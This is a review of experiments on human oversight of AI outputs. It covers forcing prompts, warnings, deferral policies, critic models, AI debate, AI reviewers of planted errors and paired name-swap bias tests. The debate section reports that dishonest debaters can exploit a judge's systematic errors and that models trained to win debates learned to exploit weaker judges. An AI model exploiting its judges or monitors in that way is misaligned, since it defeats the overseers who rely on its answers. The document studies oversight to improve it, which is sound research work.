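A cognitive forcing function is a prompt that makes people stop and think before they can proceed. Doctors and pilots were the first to use such prompts, which include checklists and rules that a doctor must consider a second diagnosis before accepting the first. Researchers have since tried them on people who review AI answers. They have also tried warnings, highlighted words, source documents and rules for deciding which cases a person should see.

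A trial has to measure both how many errors reviewers catch and how many sound outputs they wrongly reject. In the earlier batch of 200 explanations, 20 were flawed. If a procedure makes a reviewer reject 10 percentage points more of both the flawed and the sound explanations, she catches 2 more flaws but wrongly rejects 18 more sound explanations. The change is worthwhile only if a missed flaw does more than nine times as much harm as a wrongful rejection. If a procedure instead made her better at telling flawed explanations from sound ones, she could catch the same 2 additional flaws with far fewer wrongful rejections.

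### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

In one procedure, the reviewer reaches her own answer before she sees the AI's. She opens the company's file, reads the November letter and puts the allowance at $3 million. When she then sees the AI's figure of $1.2 million, she knows there is a difference to explain, and she has already done most of the checking. Judging first should be a good way to find omissions, because she reads the file before the AI's account can influence her view of what matters in it. But she does most of the work herself, so the AI saves her little time.

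Buçinca et al. tested cognitive forcing on AI advice in 2021. According to Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), it reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people often found the most effective versions frustrating and cumbersome. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) likewise reports that such gains often come with reduced usability.

Later accounts differ on what people had to do. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, describe making a prediction before seeing the AI's, while Ghosh and colleagues describe considering why the AI might be wrong. These tasks could work quite differently. A reviewer who predicts first has her own judgment as evidence, whereas one who looks for faults has already read the AI's answer and may also find objections to sound answers.

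More recent experiments often have people answer before they see advice, but don't test whether this helps. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had everyone answer alone first. They argue that people who see the advice immediately have less reason to engage with the task, which can inflate overreliance. That is plausible, but the experiment had no comparison group that skipped the first answer. Cohen and colleagues' study, in which 27 students solved puzzles in stages, also lacked a comparison group.

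For each extra point of confidence students had in their first answer, on a 1-to-5 scale, their odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer were about 42% lower. This helps confident reviewers when they are right, but it may lead them to reject good advice when they are wrong.

### Questions about the AI's plan

In their own experiment, Ghosh and colleagues placed the pause after people had read the AI's work. They recruited 214 people through Prolific in July and August 2025. Each person reviewed five pieces of writing, such as a tidied-up version of a city council's minutes. GPT-4o had produced a plan and a draft for each. Two of the plans were sound, and the other three contained a planted error that carried over into the draft: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant extra steps.

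Everyone first rated how ready the plan and draft were for use. The next screen depended on the group:

- The control group just clicked "Proceed".
- The assumptions group picked at least one step of the plan and said what the AI must have assumed, either by choosing from a list or by writing their own answer.
- The what-if group named the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
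- The fourth group answered both kinds of question.

People then rated the work again and wrote feedback, which the researchers compared with the planted errors to measure overreliance and underreliance.

Overreliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the what-if group. This was the only difference in overreliance that was significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.008). Neither group differed clearly from the control group. Underreliance was highest in the control group and lowest in the assumptions group, but none of these differences were significant after correction.

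The paper shows overreliance rates only in charts. Based on the reported effect size (a Cramér's V of 0.19), the gap between the assumptions and what-if groups should be sizeable, at about 15 to 19 percentage points, if the average rate was between 20% and 80%. The comparison between the assumptions group and the control group was inconclusive, and this is the comparison an employer needs when choosing between the assumptions prompt and no prompt.

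An appendix casts further doubt on the results. It adjusts for differences between people and tasks, and gives an accuracy of 33% for the assumptions group, 42% for the group with both prompts, 52% for the control group and 58% for the what-if group. This exactly reverses the unadjusted order, although Ghosh and colleagues call the two analyses consistent. People were also less accurate on flawed plans than on other tasks in the main results, but more accurate on them in the appendix.

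Both reversals would make sense if the appendix had counted wrong judgments instead of right ones. The assumptions group would then have been right 67% of the time and the control group 48%. But this explanation doesn't appear in the paper. The p-value for the comparison between these two groups is also 0.002 in one place and 0.33 in another, a larger gap than a correction for multiple comparisons would normally produce. Someone needs to reanalyse the data before anyone relies on the result.

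The two prompts called for different kinds of thinking, but the assumptions group also got extra information about the plan. GPT-4o had written the list of possible assumptions, including one false option for each step, whereas the what-if questions came from a template. For the $1.2 million allowance, a reviewer might have to identify what assumption about the largest customer the figure depends on, or say what would happen if that customer stopped paying. Either question could lead her to check the file, and it isn't obvious in advance which would work better.

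The prompts did not make the work feel significantly harder, but the trial gives no figures for the time they took. People rated the double prompt as the most helpful, although it did not clearly reduce either kind of error. In separate interviews with 12 people, one participant said that thinking about assumptions had helped them notice the plan favored one stakeholder's perspective over another's, which the task had not called for. This resembles noticing an embedded bias, but the researchers had not planted a bias, so they couldn't measure how many people would miss one.

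### Warnings and highlighted words

A warning requires much less work from the reviewer. Bo and colleagues gave 400 people advice from GPT-4o, either unchanged or with one of three changes. One group saw a permanent disclaimer with the advice. Another saw highlighting on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest. A third got advice that implied an answer without stating it, so they had to draw the conclusion themselves.

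A language model assigns a probability to each token it might write next, and a highlighting system can colour the improbable ones. The colour marks uncertainty about the choice of word, which may be unrelated to uncertainty about the fact. In the explanation of the allowance, the model might give "in line with" and "consistent with" similar probabilities but give "September" a very high one. Highlighting also can't show omissions, such as a letter that the text doesn't mention.

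Each person answered two difficult LSAT questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars, first alone and then with advice that was sometimes wrong. For the jars, advice is worth taking if it is closer to the true number than the person's own guess. If a jar holds 403 chickpeas and someone guesses 200, advice of 300 is wrong but still brings her closer. Similarly, an AI's figure for an allowance can be too low but still better than the reviewer's.

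The changes reduced overreliance, but mainly because people followed the AI less overall, even when it was right. The tradeoff was something like 2 extra errors caught for 18 correct answers wrongly rejected. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) likewise concludes from the trial that adding friction can lower reliance without making people better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

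The disclaimer was the only change that improved the balance between the two errors, and it did so only on the LSAT questions. Since it looked the same beside right and wrong advice, perhaps it just made people think harder, as the hedges that Kim and colleagues tested may have done. Each person saw advice on only four questions, so we can't know from this trial whether anyone would still notice the disclaimer after a month.

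Highlighting had the least effect on reliance and worsened people's opinion of the advice. Implied answers made people better at relying on themselves in both tasks, but people took significantly longer with them. In some conditions, people's confidence rose more after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one. An organisation that rechecks only its reviewers' least confident decisions could therefore miss many of the wrong decisions.

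### Source documents beside the answer

Reviewers can check more easily when they can open the source on the same screen. Warren and colleagues studied how people use such sources when judging an AI fact-checker. The 208 participants each saw eight claims from fact-checking websites such as Snopes. Each claim came with a verdict from Qwen2.5-14B (a mid-sized, openly available language model), a percentage for its certainty, and two documents it had based the verdict on. Participants could click to open the documents, but the publishers' names were not shown.

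One group also read an explanation of the verdict. A second read an explanation of the model's certainty, which described, for example, where the two documents conflicted. The third saw only a restatement of the verdict and percentage. Participants had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or ask for more research.

Participants overwhelmingly said the documents were their most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong and whether or not they had an explanation. Those with explanations used the documents less, but turned to the documents when an explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. Participants tended to use the explanations if they trusted the AI more and the documents if they trusted it less.

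Every group could open the documents, so the experiment can't show that access to sources reduces overreliance. It does suggest that adding an explanation may lead people to consult the sources less. Checking the sources when an explanation seems flawed is sensible, but the account of the punctual customer doesn't seem flawed. The documents also wouldn't help with the November letter, because they are the ones the AI used. A reviewer would need to see the rest of the file.

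In pilot sessions, participants often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers therefore asked them whether to use the AI's verdict, rather than whether each claim was true, and added the time limit. People may well prefer to judge for themselves when the evidence is two short documents, but a company's file can run to thousands of pages.

Warren and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which linking answers to their sources reduced overreliance, although people opened a link only 22% to 28% of the time. They suspect the sources' credibility helped more than their contents. The links led to accurate information that the experimenters had vetted. If unopened links reassure people, invented references like those in Deloitte's report could too. Co-author Sun's thesis reprints the fact-checking experiment as a chapter, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence.

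### Arguments for and against

An ordinary explanation supports one answer. Si et al. (2024) studied contrastive explanations, which present the case both for and against a claim. Warren and colleagues cite this work as evidence that contrasting information can help people reason more critically about an AI's answer. They also describe a more radical proposal, "evaluative AI", in which the system gives evidence for and against each possible outcome without recommending one.

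Two-sided explanations could help with omissions, because a system that has to argue against the $1.2 million figure could use the November letter as evidence, but only if it has the letter. The system could also write a plausible case against a sound allowance, and reviewers might then reject more good estimates. This is a serious concern because, in the experiment in *Plausibility Machines*, AI explanations led readers to see bias in nearly neutral articles.

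The closest result with rates for both kinds of error is from Cohen and colleagues' LSAT experiment, where students made fewer errors of each kind when ChatGPT-5 commented on every answer option. But those questions were self-contained, whereas the reviewer of an allowance would have to check two arguments against the file instead of one. No trial has measured how much longer that takes.

### Choosing which cases a person sees

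Every procedure so far assumes that a person reviews every case. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, latest version August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky ask which cases people should review and what to tell them about the AI's opinion.

Suppose an AI gives each statement a probability x of being true, and these probabilities are calibrated, so that 70% of the statements it rates at 70% are true. A computer that always picks the likelier answer is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Let V(x) be the proportion of statements that people classify correctly when they are told x. The best achievable accuracy at each x is then

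W(x) = max{V(x), x, 1 − x}

If V(x) is the largest of the three, a person should make the decision. Otherwise, the computer should. The designer doesn't need to know why people succeed or fail, because V already reflects their knowledge, effort and biases. The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. That assumption would be false if, for example, the wording around the number also affected their accuracy.

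The shape of V determines how much to tell people. In the experiment, people who saw a probability of 24% were right about 73% of the time, and people who saw 81% were right about 79% of the time, for an average of 76%. If they had seen only the midpoint, about 53%, they would have been right roughly 63% of the time. When V is convex, meaning it curves upwards as it does here, people do best when they see the exact probability.

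To estimate V, Agarwal and colleagues had 1,501 people each judge 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia. Participants saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as GPT-4o alone (73.3%), but not always about the same statements. When GPT-4o put the probability at 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it put the probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it.

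The researchers then used these results to design five policies and tested them on new participants, who made 80,000 judgments in all.

| Who decided, and what people saw | Accuracy | Average human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decided everything, without the AI's assessment | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decided everything and saw the exact probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decided everything and saw one of three rough probabilities | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
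| The computer decided confident cases; people saw only an average probability for the rest | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| The computer decided confident cases; people saw the exact probability for the rest | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Letting the AI decide the cases where its confidence was high raised accuracy by 2.6 points and cut human time by more than half, counting automated statements as taking no time. Telling people the AI's exact probability in the remaining cases added almost nothing. The accuracy predicted from the first stage was within 1.6 points of the result for every policy, which is good support for the method.

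People gave the AI's predictions too little weight and also put in less effort themselves. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a 100% chance of being true than when it gave a 50% chance. On average, though, seeing the AI's probability saved only about 4 seconds per statement, and the reduced effort made people's own information only slightly less accurate.

The larger problem was overconfidence. Of the statements that people in the first stage called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that accuracy would rise by 2.2 points if people combined their own information with the AI's correctly. Removing their overconfidence in their own information would account for 1.7 of those points, and removing their tendency to underweight the AI's information for only 0.1. Evidently, people can search less because the AI sounds sure and still overrule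 it because they trust their own judgment too much.

Professionals may err for a different reason than amateurs. An earlier study by Agarwal and other colleagues found that radiologists judged their own information about right but gave the AI's too little weight. The auditors who discounted evidence from their firm's AI system may have been doing the same. If so, amateurs would benefit more from seeing how often they have been wrong, and professionals from seeing the AI's track record.

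After their experiment, Cohen and colleagues calculated what a similar policy would have achieved with their puzzles. They replaced the student's answer with the AI's whenever the AI's top answer was far more probable than its second choice. Accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5%. The gain would have come from less underreliance, with the share of the AI's right answers kept in the final decisions rising from 75.8% to 95.0%. But the share of its wrong answers that were corrected would have fallen from 37.5% to 31.2%. They did not test the policy on new students.

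People can improve accuracy less when the AI is better. Agarwal and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol, with web access, on 5,000 of the statements and combined its probabilities with their 2024 estimate of V. The model alone was right 86.4% of the time. If cases were divided between people and the model in the best way, people would decide 13.9% of them, but accuracy would rise only to 86.7%. If people decided every case after seeing the model's probability, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The figures involving people are projections, because the study had no new participants. Of 20 apparent model errors the researchers checked, 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database, so the model's real accuracy is probably higher.

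This approach would be hard to apply to the allowance. Calibrating the AI's probabilities requires many past cases with known answers, and the right answer for an accounting estimate is rarely known.

Automating the cases where a system is confident could also hide a bias in it. Suppose a lending system reports 90% confidence for each of 200 applicants, 100 from each of two ethnic groups, and is right about 96 in the first group and 84 in the second. It looks perfectly calibrated because it is right about 180 of the 200, but it makes four times as many mistakes about the second group. No reviewer would look at any of these applicants, because all their cases would be automated.

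### The procedures compared

In the table, "no clear difference" means that the trial could not rule out chance. A small or even moderate effect may still exist.

| Procedure | Effect on overreliance | Effect on underreliance | Time cost | Bias detection tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging first and similar forced pauses | Lower than with ordinary explanations in 2021 | Not settled; confident people may reject good advice | High if the reviewer works through the case herself | No |
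| Naming the AI's assumptions | Lower than with what-if questions; no clear difference from no prompt | No clear difference | No figures; workload felt similar | No |
| What-if questions | Higher than with naming assumptions; no clear difference from no prompt | No clear difference | No figures; workload felt similar | No |
| Permanent disclaimer | Lower in at least some conditions | Tended to rise, but the balance improved on LSAT questions | Little to read | No |
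| Uncertainty highlighting | Smallest effect of the three changes to advice | Tended to rise with these changes overall | Not established | No |
| Implied answers | Lower in at least some conditions | Tended to rise with these changes overall | Significantly longer | No |
| Source documents on screen | Unknown, since every group had them | Unknown, for the same reason | Reading time, within a five-minute limit | No |
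| Arguments for and against | Promising, but not established for long explanations | Could rise if the case against a sound answer persuades | More to read and check | No |
| Automating confident cases | Not measured separately; overall accuracy rose 2.6 points | Not measured separately | Fell from 45 to 20 seconds per statement | No |

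## Trials of a second reader and of tests across many cases

A second reader that has already looked for flaws could also help a reviewer. Suppose an AI system with access to the company's whole file reports that the explanation of the $1.2 million allowance leaves out a November letter about the largest customer. The accountant can check this by opening one letter instead of searching thousands of pages. But she may trust the second reader's report as readily as she would have trusted the explanation, and a short list of problems could convince her that there are no others.

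### A critic that lists possible flaws

A critic model is a language model that reads a question and an answer and lists possible problems with the answer. For each problem, it quotes a passage and explains what may be wrong with it, so a person can check whether the objection is sound. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a critic called CriticGPT at OpenAI to review programs that ChatGPT had written (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024).

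McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs and describe each one. The contractors then rated several critiques of each altered program, and the researchers used these ratings to train CriticGPT by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code unaided. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program.

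Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique often deleted its comments and less often added their own. Their critiques were more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial objections than CriticGPT's own critiques, but more than the critiques contractors wrote unaided.

Longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more false claims. To control this tradeoff, McAleese and colleagues had the critic write 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

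reward model's score + k × number of passages criticised

A larger k favours longer critiques, with more real errors found and more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which balance would help people most.

The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that one person had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second person who read its critique substantially lowered the rating 24% of the time. Without critiques, second raters gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of the answers first rated "flawless". The comparison favours the critic, because the 24% covers only answers in which it reported a problem, and a persuasive critique could also lead someone to mark down a good answer.

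AI critics have improved since 2024, but there is still little evidence of how people use them. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a small feasibility study in which four people rated a conference paper on the basis of the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The averages are close (5.25 and 5.75), but the gap between the highest and lowest ratings was one point instead of five. With only four ratings, the difference could be chance, but the shared critique may well have anchored everyone to the same view. If it did, all four people could miss a flaw that the critique left out.

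*Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a planned randomised pilot in which 50 students will review research and lock in their first judgment. Some will then read AI feedback, while the others keep working unaided for the same length of time, so any advantage of the feedback can't be due to a longer second look. To measure both the benefits and the harms of the feedback, the researchers will count the major problems that students find, the false objections they raise and the good judgments they abandon.

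In *Skeptical Chatbot*, De Silva, Halloluwa and colleagues (2026) adapted GPT-4 to ask auditors questions instead of listing flaws. In their example, a finance chief attributes a jump in revenue to a sales push but supplies no documents, and the chatbot suggests that the auditor request them and check whether the goods were delivered. A similar question about what the largest customer has written since September would lead an auditor to the November letter. De Silva and colleagues report that the chatbot beat ordinary GPT-4 on their own benchmark, which included spotting red flags, but they describe no trial with auditors.

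### Debate before a human judge

In debate, a method that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two copies of an AI model defend opposing answers and a judge decides between them. The model defending a $3 million allowance would have a reason to search the file for the November letter, because presenting it would help the model win. The model defending $1.2 million could reply, and the accountant would hear both. Supporters of debate hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one, and that the better-supported answer will therefore usually win.

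Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser, a model that argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19 with help from GPT-4o. Half held mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptical of those views. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people and a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. Their participants judged statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half of them started with a false belief about the topic.

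| Study | What people saw | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, then a group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

In both studies, people became more accurate after a debate but not after hearing a single adviser. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, a single adviser did the most harm when it argued for the wrong answer to people who had started with the right one. Only 49% of them still had the right answer afterwards.

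However, a single adviser that is wrong half the time is a weak competitor, since most AI explanations are right more often than that. From the counts that Rahman and colleagues report, people ended up right about 84% of the time when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. With an adviser that is right in a share a of cases, people's accuracy would therefore be

0.84 × a + 0.37 × (1 − a)

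People's accuracy with an adviser matches debate's 70.1% when the adviser is right about 70% of the time. If people responded in the same way to an adviser that was right 90% of the time, their accuracy would be about 79%, well above debate's. They would still make fewer errors with debate in the cases where the adviser was wrong, but more in the cases where it was right.

The 16-point gain in the newer study, by Carro and colleagues, is also weaker evidence than it appears. The debate group started well below 50%, perhaps partly by chance, and might have moved back towards 50% on a second attempt anyway. Judging by the percentages, the group had about 92 people. By a rough calculation, that is too few to clearly distinguish either its final 57.6% or its lead over the single-adviser group's 48.8% from luck.

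Combining several people's answers after a debate gave the highest accuracy. Letting people discuss the debate did not raise accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

Critics of debate object that the judge may choose the more persuasive side instead of the right one. Using two copies of the same model makes the debaters equally skilled, but a false answer may still be easier to defend, for instance because it agrees with what the judge already believes. Carro and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Voudouris and colleagues that a dishonest debater can win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors. They also cite an experiment in which training models to win debates before a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics but taught the models to exploit the judge.

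Carro and colleagues' evidence for the objection comes from AI judges. They told some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a true belief about the topic and others a false one, then had them discuss a debate in panels of three. A copy that was alone in holding the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a copy that was alone in holding the wrong answer. In panels of different models the pattern reversed, with 18.7% abandoning the right answer and 25.8% the wrong one. These figures measure how AI judges influence each other, so they are weak evidence about how people respond to debaters. In both human studies, more people chose the right answer than the wrong one after a debate, but 30% to 42% still chose the wrong one.

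AI models are not yet dependable substitutes for human judges. When the models were assigned no beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance.

Debate also can't expose a flaw that neither side raises. Two copies of one model may both miss the letter, and if they are given only the explanation, neither has any evidence that the letter exists.

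### What AI reviewers miss

Other researchers have planted errors in documents and counted how many an AI reviewer found. Because these studies test only the AI, they show what a second reader could point out to a person, but not whether the person would act on it.

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, inserted 145 errors into 55 research papers. Some changed a number in the summary so that it contradicted the results, while others reversed a conclusion or misdescribed a chart. Each paper still contained the evidence needed to find its errors. Two openly available models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review. They found 22.2% when told to check claims against the results, tables and figures.

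The instruction takes almost no effort to add, but it left 78% of the errors undetected. Alharbi doesn't report how often it led the models to object to sound passages, so it may just have made them object more often, whether or not a passage was wrong. The ordinary reviews also missed every reversed trend, such as a claim that larger models are less accurate when the tables show they are more accurate. When the models received the papers' figures as well as the text, they found fewer errors and gave higher scores.

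Newer models do much better. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, tested OpenAIReview, which reads a paper one passage at a time and keeps a running summary of its definitions and claims. With GPT-5.5, OpenAIReview found 71.6% of the planted errors, compared with 59.8% when the same model reviewed the whole paper with a single prompt. OpenAIReview found 85.2% of errors in experimental design but only 47.3% of small changes to equations and numbers. The papers and errors differed from Alharbi's, so the gap between 22% and 72% can't be attributed entirely to better models.

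Nguyen and colleagues ran the system with six models, which together found 83.3% of the errors. Given their individual detection rates, the models would together have found over 99% if they had missed errors independently. They therefore tend to miss the same errors, perhaps because some errors are hard for any reader or because the models have similar weaknesses. An organisation that adds a second AI reader should expect a smaller gain than if the two readers missed errors independently.

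Human and AI reviewers often criticised different parts of a paper. Nguyen and colleagues compared the paragraphs that human reviewers had criticised in 70 real papers with those that at least one of three AI systems flagged. On average, people and AI both flagged 7.2 paragraphs per paper, people alone flagged 9.0, and AI alone flagged 14.7. Both flagged 23% of all the flagged paragraphs. People wrote 39% of all comments but 80% of those about novelty and other broad concerns. AI reviewers concentrated more on claims, experiments and mathematics.

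This makes an AI system a promising partner for a human reviewer, but different comments are useful only if they are correct, and these papers had no list of known errors to check them against. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives some evidence of quality. It had 45 expert scientists judge individual criticisms of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. They judged that 92.3% of the top-rated human reviewer's points were correct. The three AI reviewers scored 6 to 10 percentage points lower, so the experts judged roughly one in six of their criticisms to be wrong. But the AI reviewers raised more significant issues, and they did at least as well as the lowest-rated human on every measure.

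False objections also bother people in practice. Nguyen and colleagues put OpenAIReview online and analysed 283 comments that users disliked. An AI judge classed 38.5% of these as false alarms and 17.3% as trivial. Users voted on only 2.5% of all comments, and likes outnumbered dislikes by 1.44 to 1, so the 38.5% is not a false-alarm rate for the whole system.

A cheaper way to get a second reader is to open a fresh session with the same AI model. The session that produced a document still contains the model's earlier instructions and reasoning, which may bias it towards approving its own work. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, technical documents and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them under four conditions.

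| Review by Claude Opus 4.6 | Planted errors found | Objections that matched a planted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review in the same session | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| A second review in the same session | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| Fresh session, with the original instructions | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Fresh session, with the document only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |

F1 combines the two other columns and is high only when both are high. Reviewing the document in a fresh session scored higher on F1 than reviewing it a second time in the same session. But it did not score significantly higher than a single review in the same session (p = 0.26), and it found slightly fewer errors.

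Song's first version claimed that the fresh session was better than all three alternatives. His second version withdrew part of that claim after he excluded one of the three runs of the single same-session review. Most of that run's error descriptions also appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results, so he couldn't confirm that they came from the model. If he had kept the run, the fresh session's lead would have been significant.

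In the fresh session, the model found 48% of factual errors but only 19% of omissions. Removing the earlier conversation may keep a model's previous reasoning from influencing its review, but it doesn't give the model information about what the document should have included.

### Comparing the same case under different names

A second reader who sees one file at a time is as poorly placed to detect embedded bias as the people in the résumé experiment were. To judge whether a bank's AI system refused a loan because of the applicant's group, the reader would need to know whether the system would have refused the same application under a different name.

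A tester can find out whether the name on an application affects the result by submitting the application again with a different name. For example, she could submit two versions of each of 400 loan applications, identical except that one has a name common in group A and the other has a name common in group B.

| | Group B version approved | Group B version refused |
|---|---|---|
| **Group A version approved** | 250 | 28 |
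| **Group A version refused** | 8 | 114 |

The decision is the same in 364 pairs and different in 36. In 28 of those 36, the system refuses only the group B version, and in the other 8 it refuses only the group A version. Some of the differences may be random, because a language model can give different answers to the same text. But random differences should go against each group about equally often, so the tester must check whether a 28 to 8 split is too uneven to be chance.

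McNemar's test, which Carro and colleagues used to compare people's answers before and after a debate, answers this question. If the name made no difference, the number of pairs that went against group B would average 18, with a standard deviation of √(36 × ½ × ½) = 3. The actual number is 10 higher, or 3.33 standard deviations. Squaring this gives McNemar's statistic, which the tester can also calculate directly:

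(28 − 8)² ÷ (28 + 8) = 400 ÷ 36 = 11.1

A split at least this uneven in either direction would occur by chance about once in a thousand tests (p ≈ 0.001).

Without the pairing, the tester would probably miss the bias. The system approved 69.5% of the group A versions and 64.5% of the group B versions. If those rates came from 400 unrelated applicants in each group, the 5-point gap could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.13), because the applicants would also differ in income, debts and other ways. Changing only the name removes those differences. The tester still needs many files. At the same rates, 40 pairs would produce about 3 in which only the group A version was approved and 1 in which only the group B version was, too few to show bias.

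Someone who read the explanations for all 142 refusals of group B versions might still find a sensible reason in each, although 28 of those applicants would have received a loan under the other name. The test doesn't show which decision in a pair was right, since the system may have been too harsh on one version or too lenient on the other. The bank would have to review the 36 pairs again to decide.

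A similar test could detect a slant in explanations of accounting estimates. An auditor could prepare 200 files, each containing one letter with good news about a customer and one with equally important bad news. If the AI's explanation mentioned only the good news in 40 files and only the bad news in 12, McNemar's statistic would be 28² ÷ 52 = 15.1, with a p-value of about 0.0001. That would be strong evidence that the system tends to leave out bad news more often than good news.

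An organisation could also send the two versions of each file through its whole process, with a different person reviewing each version. If the decisions still differed by name after review, human oversight would not have removed the bias.

### A test of hiring decisions

*The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*, from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, describes a test in which researchers changed only the names and pronouns in job applicants' résumés and interview transcripts, then had 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral evaluate them. The models rated women and members of racial minorities slightly higher than White men with identical qualifications, often by a few percentage points.

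The researchers had also tried the adverse impact ratio, a common measure that divides one group's selection rate by another's. It showed some disparities but was too imprecise to support strong conclusions. This can happen because the ratio doesn't account for how applicants are matched. In the loan example, each applicant in one group has an exact counterpart in the other, but the ratio (64.5 ÷ 69.5, or 0.93) uses only the two groups' overall rates.

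The small preference persisted when the researchers reworded the instructions, removed the interview transcripts or described a mostly White district instead of a diverse one. The researchers suggest that developers may have overcorrected when training the models to avoid bias. The preference runs in the opposite direction to the moderate bias that Wilson and colleagues took from three other models for their résumé experiment. A company therefore can't assume it knows which group its system favours, and should test the system on the kind of decision it will make.

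### Biases that paired tests can miss

A tester finds only the biases she tests for. A name may suggest gender or ethnicity, but it doesn't reliably indicate disability or whether an applicant has children. Testing one characteristic at a time can also mislead. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, cites an experiment by An and colleagues in which several leading models gave higher scores to women and lower scores to Black men. A test that compared only women with men would show the advantage for women but not the disadvantage specific to Black men.

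Proxies such as an applicant's postcode, university or use of language, which Webster lists, are harder to detect. If the bank's system marks down everyone from a postcode where mostly group B lives, it will refuse both versions of an application from there, and the tester will count the pair as evidence of equal treatment. She could change the postcode too, but a postcode may also affect the value of a house that secures the loan. She would then have to decide which effects of a postcode are fair, and she can't determine that from the statistics.

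Changing only the name can also produce an unrealistic file. An applicant with a name common in group A might belong to a students' union for group B, and a system may respond to the mismatch instead of the name. Changing the membership too makes the file more believable, but the two versions then differ in more than the name. Names can suggest social class or age as well as ethnicity, so even a clear result doesn't show which of these the system responded to.

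A system can also pass the test because it can't judge applicants at all. If it scored every application 92 out of 100, the two versions would always get the same score and McNemar's test would show no bias. Webster calls this an "illusion of neutrality". He had eight AI platforms rate fictitious résumés that differed only in the name and email address, and then tested whether the platforms could evaluate candidates. Some that had appeared unbiased were relying on superficial keyword matching.

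Webster therefore recommends testing competence along with bias. The bank could add 100 applications that experienced lenders consider clearly sound and 100 that they consider clearly unsound. If the system approved 70 of each, it could not tell them apart, and an even split between groups A and B would be no reason to trust its decisions.
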